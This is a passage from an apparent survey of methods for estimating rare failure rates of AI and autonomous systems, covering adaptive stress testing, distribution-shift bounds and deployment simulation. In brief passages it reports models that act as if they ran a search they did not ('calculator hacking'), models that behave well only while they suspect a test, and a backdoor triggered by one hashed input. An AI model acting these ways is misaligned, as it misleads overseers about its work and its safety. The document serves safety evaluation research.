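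Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee useful estimates of very rare failures. If a failure has probability p, estimating it from N samples gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/(N + 1). It would therefore satisfy the error bound for every failure too rare for sampling to find. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

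An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In another version of the conjecture, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC considers doubling the compute a small drawback if it avoids a catastrophe. It also accepts that accurate estimates are impossible in general, since the problem is at least NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. But it hopes that knowing how training produced the weights will make the estimates good enough.

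### Networks with random weights

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function. They estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through them.

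The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. The effect of multiplying by weights on means and covariances is easy to calculate exactly. The effect of the fixed function is harder to calculate, but there is often a formula for it too. For example, if a number is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the function replaces negative values with zero, the new mean is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Later activations aren't exactly normal, so the method also tracks statistics called cumulants of third order and higher. These are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one.

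On networks with two hidden layers and a width of 256, the most efficient versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that the method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough, but the proof covers only polynomial functions.

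They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers, using as much computation as 5,695 samples. The error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times lower than one in 5,695. Naive sampling would need around six million samples for that precision. The method beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

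In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares estimation for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. Independent random weights make most activations nearly uncorrelated, but training can create strong dependencies between them. ARC describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The next layer computes the function again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time may treat the answers as independent coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

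In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It has since offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*), but the contest is also about random networks.

### The inputs and failures that matter

The evidence from trained language models is limited to networks of up to four layers and single-token failures. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could block a dangerous token, and that the serious risks involve long outputs or actions in the world. Every target in their experiment also occurred at least once across 4.3 billion random inputs. ARC's argument is about failures that no search can find, which have no reference answer to check an estimate against.

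To estimate a more realistic failure, the developer needs a precise definition of it. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as a second model answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. The estimator must then analyse both models together, and the result includes the second model's mistakes. ARC warns that if the detector raises false alarms on a harmless model more often than a deceptive model misbehaves, the developer can't use the estimate to tell the two models apart.

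The developer also has to specify the input distribution. QLD needs only samples, so a developer could run it on logged queries, but cumulant propagation needs a formula for the distribution. Neither method solves the problem of the secret signal. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that output as 2^−256, or about 10^−77.

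Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input has one particular hash. On random inputs, 10^−77 would be an excellent estimate of the failure rate, and a developer would reasonably ignore it. But if somebody sends the matching input, the model will fail. ARC concedes that testers who can't produce such an input, or don't know about it, may miss the danger even with ARC's methods. It hopes that an estimator could eventually use any information the model has about the inputs it will receive, but it has no working method for this.

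## The case for stress testing without a failure rate

Many testers think they can leave estimating the failure rate until later. They put a system under hard conditions, look for failures, fix what they find and start again. If a self-driving car hits people who step off the kerb, its developer should fix the problem whether it happens once in a thousand crossings or once in a million.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give a practical reason for stress testing without a failure rate: finding a rare failure by random testing can take more attempts than training. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, which took fewer than 300,000 attempts. A typical humanoid then fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a random test would need some 330,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

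### Ways of making a test hard

The simplest stress test corrupts a system's inputs by increasing amounts until its performance breaks down. *DeepStress* (2026) does this to search agents, which are language models that search repeatedly before answering. It gives them synthetic documents and controls how trustworthy, relevant and factual those documents are.

Experts can also write scenarios by hand, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. They start with a description in words, choose ranges for quantities such as speed and visibility, and then pick a value for each. This works well for dangers somebody has thought of.

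Some failures need two conditions at once, so other tests combine conditions systematically. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting saying, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. This process produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and in over 70,000 of them, twelve leading models gave substantially different kinds of answer. The sample still covered under 3% of the 5.5 million possible pairs, and there are about six billion possible triples.

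Automated search uses the results so far to choose the next test. For example, *ProbeLLM* (2026) builds a tree of test questions for a language model. It adds new questions mostly where earlier ones exposed failures, but it also tries branches it has explored less.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely way a system could fail. A search agent controls the system's surroundings in a simulator and learns by trial and error:

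1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation.
2. At each step, the search agent chooses a disturbance x, such as a sensor error or another driver's swerve. The system under test reacts as it normally would.
3. The agent receives a reward of ln p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of that disturbance in the current state s. Unlikely disturbances therefore lower its score more than likely ones.
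4. If the run ends in failure, the agent receives a large bonus. If it doesn't, the agent loses points in proportion to how far the system stayed from failing.
5. The agent adjusts its choices to raise its total score, and the simulator starts again.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. So among all the runs that end in failure, the one with the highest score is the most likely one:

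maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, provided that the run ends in failure

Without the reward for likelihood, the search would keep returning crashes that no car could avoid, such as an oncoming driver swerving across at the last moment. The method needs no access to the system's internals.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. In one scenario, a pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the nearest lane and walks towards the road. The search agent controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The most likely acceleration is zero, so the agent's penalty is smallest if the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed. The agent found that this alone was almost enough to cause a collision. The car ignored anyone who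 wasn't yet in the road, so it had very little time to brake. Making the car watch for people beyond the kerb would fix this.

Koren and colleagues knew about this flaw and had left it in to see whether the search would exploit it. In their other two scenarios, the agent steered a pedestrian into the car. The researchers blamed the pedestrian for those collisions, which gave the car's designer nothing to fix. A search that counted only collisions caused by the car would avoid such cases, but it would need a formal rule for assigning blame.

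The aircraft study by Lee and colleagues is stronger evidence because it tested prototypes of a real system, ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

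### Learning where to look from weaker versions

Adaptive stress testing works best when the tester can measure how close a run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues developed a method for cases where the tester learns only whether the system failed. An agent fails much more often early in training, so they used those early failures to train a neural network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

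| Typical cost of finding one failure | Simulated driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 runs, 2.7 hours | 110,000 runs, 77 hours |
| Guided testing | 5 runs, 1.1 minutes | 33 runs, 6 minutes |
| Training the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |

With importance weights, the same predictor can also estimate the failure rate, but measuring the humanoid's rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 runs.

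The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. The predictor only has to identify the conditions that are riskiest for the finished agent, not estimate how often it fails, but training can change which conditions those are. Uesato and colleagues also reran the exact conditions that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid, none of them caused a fall any more, though it still fell in other conditions. Their predictor still worked because it had learned general patterns. It would probably miss a failure that only a more capable model can produce, such as recognising a test and behaving well until it is over.

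### Automated tests of language models and agents

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that plan actions from unreliable sensor readings. The disturbances include rewording the prompt without changing its meaning.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for failures in agents that edit code, fill in spreadsheets or serve customers. The system starts from a task that an agent has failed, builds variations of it and has a language model explain each new failure. Across 22 combinations of model and supporting software, it built 347 test environments and collected 1,244 failures. Some agents finished a calculation but never saved the file, and others planned an action without carrying it out.

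The system then checks its explanations by building new tasks that should trigger the same mistake. Of the 119 explanations it tested, 48 described mistakes that never recurred, and only 20 described mistakes that recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks. A developer who fixed every failure on the list would therefore spend much of their effort on quirks of single tests. Automatic checks and a reviewing model also rejected 987 of 1,451 draft versions of the tests, often because an agent could pass without doing the work.

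A search over many conditions will also find some where the model looks weak only by chance. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) guard against this by searching on one set of tasks and checking the result on another. They compared three ways of running an agent on 80 tasks. On the first 40, adding a planning and checking step to Qwen3-8B raised its success rate by 3.75 percentage points. On the other 40, the gain was zero. The search for task types where the gain disappeared also didn't produce a stable answer. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a real difference, but a developer who had looked only at the first 40 would not have had good evidence for either the gain or the task types where it seemed to disappear.

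### Why the results don't give a rate

The 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters measure how well the search works, not how dangerous the aircraft system is. In ordinary simulations of about six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000. Failure rates in language-model tests also depend on how the scenarios are chosen. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. All five broke or arguably broke the rules in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most. Neither figure estimates how often this happens in real use, because even the random scenarios came from a process designed to create conflicts.

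A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues say that in the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible from the starting point or the search missed it. A search that finds a failure may keep finding the same one and miss others, as Corso and colleagues show for adaptive stress testing on their pendulum.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that scenario-based testing of self-driving cars needs a statistical basis. They consider when a tester should stop. Covering every combination of conditions, a common criterion for stopping, doesn't give the probability of a crash. Coverage also depends on how the tester divides continuous quantities such as speed into bands.

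They also question whether scenario tests always make a car safer than the same number of random tests would. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 tests equally among ten types of scenario, and a single fault makes the car fail in 1% of cases of one type. The 100 tests of that type have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If the type makes up 0.1% of driving, the fault causes one failure in 100,000 scenarios, and 1,000 random tests would have a 1% chance of revealing it. If the type makes up half of driving, the fault causes one failure in 200 scenarios, and random tests would have a 99% chance. Scenario tests are therefore better at finding faults in rare conditions, but those faults may add little to the overall failure rate.

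Most scenario tests run in a simulator, so Zhao and colleagues propose a check on its accuracy. The tester estimates the failure rate on the road and in the simulator, and accepts the simulator if they can be at least 1 − α confident that the two rates differ by less than ε. In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They allow a difference of two percentage points and require 95% confidence. The data give only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails the check. An improved simulator with 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) passes.

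This check doesn't work for rare failures. If a car had no crashes in 500 road scenarios, a simulator in which it never crashed would match those results perfectly, although the true crash rate could be as high as 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say confidence in the simulator must also come from evidence about its physics and how its developers built it.

### Combining results from different conditions

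Stress-test results can contribute to an overall rate if the tester knows how common each condition is. If condition i makes up a share w_i of real use, and the system fails at rate p_i within it, then

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

provided that the k conditions cover all real use and don't overlap. The table works this out for an imaginary chatbot. Its last three columns give the failures that each condition adds per million queries of all kinds.

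| Condition | Share of queries | Failures in the test | Best estimate | If the failure rate is at its 95% upper bound | If the share is at the top of its range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 98.9% | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | 296 | 0 |
| Very long conversations | 1%, perhaps up to 2% | 2 of 1,000 | 20 | 63 | 40 |
| Deliberate attacks | 0.1%, perhaps up to 1% | 50 of 500 | 100 | 125 | 1,000 |

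The largest uncertainty is how common attacks are. Running 2,000 attacks instead of 500, with the same 10% success rate, would lower the 125 only to about 112, whereas finding out whether attacks make up 0.1% or 1% of queries could change the total by 900. The next largest uncertainty comes from ordinary queries, even though none of them failed. Stress tests can't reduce it because it depends on the number of ordinary queries tested.

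The 10% failure rate for attacks may also be wrong for this sum. It applies only if the test attacks are typical of real ones, but stress testers usually pick the most effective attacks they can find. If real attacks succeed only 1% of the time, they add 10 failures per million queries, not 100.

Developers can estimate the shares from logs that record the conditions of each use. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for a self-driving car, with labels such as "urban", "daytime" and "dry". For a chatbot, somebody must first recognise which queries are attacks, and successful attackers often disguise theirs. The share of attacks can also rise suddenly after release if an effective one spreads online. A developer who can't estimate the share precisely can calculate the highest total over a range of plausible mixes, the same method used in formal bounds for changed conditions.

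## Whether a bound survives a change in operating conditions

Most of the methods so far assume that deployment resembles either the test or a known model of deployment, whereas stress testers expect conditions to change. How much a change weakens a bound depends on how large the change can be and on what kind of limit the tester can place on it.

### If no input becomes more than M times as common

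Let P(x) be the share of test queries that are x, P′(x) the share in deployment, and Q(x) the elicitation probability, the chance that x produces a failure. The failure rate in the test is p = Σ P(x)Q(x). In deployment it is

p′ = Σ P′(x)Q(x) = Σ [P′(x)/P(x)] P(x)Q(x)

If the density ratio P′(x)/P(x) never exceeds M, replacing it with M can only make the sum larger, so

p′ ≤ M Σ P(x)Q(x) = Mp

If no query becomes more than M times as common in deployment as it was in testing, a failure rate of p in testing can rise to at most Mp. It reaches Mp only if every query that can cause a failure becomes M times as common. After n test queries without a failure, the bound for deployment is therefore about 3M/n, so a developer who wants to allow for M = 10 needs ten times as many test queries to claim the same bound.

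The derivation assumes that Q(x) stays the same, so it doesn't cover a retrained model. It also requires every kind of query in deployment to have had some chance of appearing in the test, because no finite M exists if P(x) is zero and P′(x) isn't.

### If only the average change is limited

A limit on every ratio is hard to check, so analysts often limit an average instead. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

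D = Σ P′(x) ln[P′(x)/P(x)]

D is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new mix, measured in nats. It is zero if the mix has not changed. If one kind of query grows from 50% to 57% of traffic and everything else shrinks in proportion, D is about 0.01 nats.

To find the worst case, treat each query together with its answer as one outcome, which either is a failure or isn't. The cheapest way to raise the share of failures from p to p′ is to multiply all the failures by the same factor, p′/p, and everything else by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). Any less even change with the same result has a higher divergence. The highest possible p′ therefore satisfies

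D = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

For p = 10^−6 and D = 1, the solution is about 9.5%. The first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000), or 1.09, and the second is 0.905 × ln(0.905), or −0.09.

| Limit on the change | Worst case if the tested rate is one in a million | Worst case if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| No input more than 10 times as common | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
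| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |

The two limits differ so much because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. In the worst case at 1 nat, failures become 95,000 times as common, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and it has a weight of just 9.5% in the average. A limit on every ratio rules out such a change. If no input becomes more than 2.7 times as common, the divergence also stays within 1 nat, but the failure rate can rise only to 2.7 in a million. Under a KL limit, even a thousandfold reduction in the tested failure rate does little to lower the worst-case rate.

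Knowing what kind of change to expect helps far more than knowing only its size. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million uses. If the average disturbance rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the failure rate rises to 1.6 in a million. No finite bound M on the density ratio covers this shift, because the ratio keeps growing as the disturbance gets larger. The divergence is only 0.005 nats, but a tester who knew nothing else about the shift would have to allow for a failure rate of nearly 0.09%.

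*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) gives bounds for cases where the tester has a formula for the operating conditions but is unsure of its parameters. It bounds the relative change in the failure rate, p, per unit change in a parameter. For the mean of a normally distributed disturbance, the bound is √(2 ln(1/p)) per standard deviation. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 5.3, compared with a true value of 4.95. The standard Cramér-Rao inequality gives 1,000, because it grows as 1/√p. The new bound applies to every failure of a given rarity, so testers don't need a separate simulation for each. However, it requires a formula for the operating conditions, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot.

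### The worst subgroup of a given size

A developer who can't predict the change may still want the system to work for every sizeable group of users. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) look for the highest average loss (a numerical measure of error) in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data. If all deployment inputs came from that subgroup, no input would become more than 1/α times as common, so α = 5% corresponds to M = 20.

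The bound Mp is calculated as if the subgroup contained all the failures. Li and colleagues instead estimate how concentrated the losses are. They train a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from chosen attributes, such as age and race. On the rest of the data, they average the loss over the share α with the highest predictions and correct for the second model's errors. Using records of 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they found that dosage models' loss on the worst 5% was up to six times their average loss, compared with the twenty times that the general bound allows.

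The larger study had models sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Four models did about equally well on images taken up to 2013.

| Model | Loss, older images | Accuracy, older images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
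| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

A tester choosing by average loss on the older images would have picked DenseNet IRM. They would have picked CLIP WiSE-FT, which performed best on the later images, if they had used worst-subgroup loss on the same older images instead. This is a success for worst-subgroup loss, although a tester might have chosen CLIP solely because it had also learned from 400 million captioned images.

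The method has too little data when failures are rare. If a test shows no failures, the second model has no examples of failure to learn from. In a test of 1,000 queries with no failures, a 5% subgroup contains 50 queries, and its bound is about 6%, twenty times the bound for the whole test. Even for ordinary medical predictions, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise results for patient subgroups with few members and few events. Testers of language models could use elicitation probabilities as the loss, since these can be measured above zero even when an ordinary sample contains no failures.

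### The smallest change that would overturn the claim

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure stability as the smallest KL divergence that raises the average cost to a chosen limit. They start from a limit on cost because they think people can more easily say how much extra error they could tolerate than choose a plausible shift size, which they call a longstanding open problem. The smallest shift that reaches the limit multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λR), where R is the cost of the case and λ is just large enough to reach the limit.

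They tried this on an American health survey, taking the position of an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict which low-income people had seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The models used 396 facts about each person. They let only ten of these facts shift, including employment, education and home visits by health workers, and asked how large a shift would raise the error rate to 44%.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability, in nats |
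|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

In the data up to 2018, LightGBM became much less accurate, while the random forest and logistic regression held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed a lot over those years. LightGBM also had the lowest score on the measure, so the measure correctly identified the fragile model, but the size of the gaps between scores was misleading. LightGBM scored only 0.07 below the random forest, while the random forest scored 0.26 below logistic regression and then did just as well.

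*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) defines a closely related measure, the s-value, as e^(−D), where D is the smallest divergence that reduces an estimated effect to zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and Gupta and Rothenhäusler treat anything above 0.6 as a warning. They also calculate the s-value for shifts in one variable at a time. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same regression slope and p-value. The first data set has an s-value of 0.465 if the whole distribution may shift. If only the distribution of the explanatory variable may shift, the s-value is 0, meaning no such shift could remove the slope.

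Without that kind of restriction, both measures make every claim about a rare failure look unstable, however good the system is. For example, a shift with a divergence of only 0.000014 nats, equivalent to an s-value of 0.99999, can raise a failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000. The measures are informative only when the tester can name the variables that might change and justify holding the others fixed.

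### Ranking the conditions

Variance-based sensitivity analysis can suggest which variables to name. Let F be 1 if a use ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The first-order Sobol index of a condition X_i is

S_i = Var(E[F | X_i]) / Var(F)

This is the share of the variance in F that X_i explains on its own. The total index also counts what X_i explains in combination with other conditions. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) analyzes a function with four inputs and a failure rate of about 1.4%. One input alone explained 25% of the variance, and an input with no effect had a total index of zero. The calculation used 600,000 points. At a failure rate of one in a million, a random sample of that size would more likely than not contain no failures.

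*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) calculates sensitivity indices from failures that a rare-event simulation has already collected, which takes almost no extra computation. When there are many inputs, though, this works for first-order indices but not for total ones.

Sensitivity indices can be hard to interpret for rare failures, which often need several conditions at once. Suppose a system fails only when two independent conditions coincide, each of which occurs once in 1,000 uses. Each condition has a first-order index of about 0.001, which makes it look irrelevant, but a total index of about 0.999, which makes it look decisive. You cannot tell from either index what would happen if one condition became more common. You can tell from a simpler ratio, which compares how common a condition is among failures with how common it is in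 ordinary use. Here the ratio is 1,000 for each condition, and if one condition becomes ten times as common, so do failures.

Sobol indices also depend on the mix of conditions in the test. If every test query is in English, language has an index of zero, even if the model fails constantly in Welsh. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) notes that methods from structural engineering usually assume the input distributions are known. Those distributions are uncertain when operating conditions change.

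### Whether confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions

If a model became less confident when conditions changed, the developer could have it decline or hand over to a person. In the satellite study, the loss depends on the probability a model gave the correct category. Giving all 62 categories equal probability would produce a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, and a model whose probabilities were accurate would do no worse than that on average, however hard the images were. On the later African images, the three models other than CLIP had higher losses, from 4.46 to 5.61, although they still chose the right category about a third of the time. They must have put high probabilities on wrong answers, so a developer who relied on their confidence to catch the change would have missed many of the errors.

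Comparing confidence scores across many predictions can still help reveal a change in conditions. In the health survey, the spread of LightGBM's predicted probabilities changed drastically between years, while the spread for the two more robust models changed less. The model's operator could have seen this change before learning who had visited a doctor. But such a comparison would not reveal a change that affects one query in a million. A language model can also give a dangerous answer with high confidence, for example by assigning high probability to the wording of instructions for a poison.

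### Changes that deployment brings about

Under an ordinary shift, such as more queries about flu in winter, Mp is usually pessimistic, because there is no reason to expect the failing queries to be the ones that multiply. Attackers, however, make those queries more common. Suppose a certain wording gets around the safety training half the time and makes up one in ten million test queries. It adds 0.05 failures per million queries. If the wording spreads online and grows to one query in 10,000, M for that wording is 1,000 and it adds 50 failures per million. An assessor who expects attackers should therefore treat Mp more as a forecast than as a worst case.

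New abilities bring new uses. Few people ask a model to manage their accounts until a model can do it, so a test based on last year's queries contains none of these requests, and no finite M applies. If a share ε of deployment is of a kind the test left out, the best available bound is

p′ ≤ (1 − ε)Mp + ε

With ε at 0.1%, the bound can't go below one in a thousand, however long the test was.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes as a threat to any inference from evaluation to deployment. Evaluations can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

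### Tests built from real conversations

The most direct remedy is to make the test resemble deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which they check after release by repeating the measurement on real traffic. OpenAI now lists the approach among its standard methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

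The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which use prompts that earlier models had failed on. The simulated conversations also looked much less like tests than traditional evaluations did.

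The simulation had more difficulty beating a simpler forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall, because many rates had barely changed. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, both in the same artificial set-up. Most of the large errors came from the set-up, which didn't reproduce the real tools and software faithfully. If it had, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

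The set-up is even harder to reproduce for agents. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, another model simulated the tools' responses, and a judge tried to pick out the real run from the simulated one. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had only the conversation. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when that model also had a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

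Outside auditors don't have a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public data are therefore worth using for chatbots, at least for misbehaviour common enough to be counted.

A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and Williams and colleagues suggest adding importance sampling for such cases. Even then, the conversations come from people using the previous model, so the method can't cover requests that people will make only to the new one.

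### What would justify a value of M

An assessor doesn't need M to hold for every input, because rearranging the first formula shows that p′/p equals the average density ratio over the failures seen under test conditions. If failing queries become three times as common on average, the failure rate triples, regardless of changes in the frequency of other queries, such as those about recipes or homework. So a useful first step is to collect failures by importance sampling or splitting, weight them to represent the tested mix, and check in the logs how the frequency of similar queries has varied between months and between releases.

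OpenAI's 2.5-fold figure is evidence of this kind, since it measures how much a change of traffic alone changed the rates of known misbehaviour. It suggests that an M of about 3 is reasonable for one ordinary chatbot update. But it comes from a single pair of releases and from failures frequent enough to measure. The rate of a failure that depends on one unusual wording could change far more.

Logs are better at ruling out a small M than at supporting one. If a kind of query never appeared in a million earlier conversations, its share could still have been as high as three in a million. If it now makes up one in 1,000, its density ratio is at least 330 and may be infinite. Such a jump can happen even after a year of steady traffic, particularly if someone is searching for a query that makes the model fail.

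Restrictions on use give firmer grounds for assuming a small M. A hospital whose model accepts only a fixed form from known staff can argue for one from how the system works. The operator of a public chatbot could track the kinds of query it tested and cap each at ten times its share in testing. M = 10 would then hold for every kind of query the operator can recognise, leaving doubt about the share ε that it can't recognise.

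## Unseen kinds of failure, linked failures and grading errors

A bound can mislead even if deployment matches the test exactly. The 3/n formula assumes that the n trials are independent and that every recorded pass is a real one. Developers also usually fix the failures a test reveals, so the rate that matters afterwards is how often the system will fail in ways nobody has seen.

### The chance of something new

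The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next query shows a new failure mode is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of queries. If a tester runs 10,000 queries and 12 failure modes appear exactly once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*).

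To see why it works, let p_i be the chance that one query shows mode i. The mode appears exactly once in n queries with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), so the expected number of such modes, divided by n, is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The mode is still unseen after n queries with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected chance of meeting a new one is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p_i in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare mode. The tester doesn't need to know how many modes exist or how common each one is.

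The estimate is rough when it rests on only 12 modes seen once. Chang and colleagues compare 95% intervals for it, and one based on the Poisson distribution runs from 0.06% to 0.21%. In their simulations, a normal interval that also uses the number of modes seen twice works better for counts this large. If six modes were seen twice, that interval would be (12 ± 1.96 √(12 + 2 × 6))/10,000, or 0.02% to 0.22%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case squared error of about 0.61/n, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points at 10,000 trials, but that worst case involves thousands of modes seen once, not 12.

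If no failure mode appears exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but the upper end of the Poisson interval is 3.7/n. A one-sided interval gives 3/n, which matches the rule of three. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share has a relative error that shrinks towards zero for every distribution.

The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts the failures. It equals the observed failure rate if every failure counts as its own mode, and zero if two or more failures all go into one broad mode. Testers should therefore choose the sorting rule before they look at the results. Choosing a rule is easier in conventional software testing, where *STADS* (2018) uses the same estimate for the chance that the next generated input makes a program do something new, such as follow a new path through its code.

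### When fixing known failures barely helps

Some large software systems have had many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini's figure, that about a third of faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, comes from data that Adams published in 1984. No test of a single copy would find such a fault, but a supplier with 10,000 copies in use would see each one about twice a year. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, Adams also found that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures in operation. Fixing those faults would therefore have removed most of the failures, even though thousands of years of running might not expose the remaining faults.

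Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, fears that road traffic is different. Koopman's 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000, all equally common. Each car drives a billion test miles, and its developers fix how it handles every kind of surprise they see.

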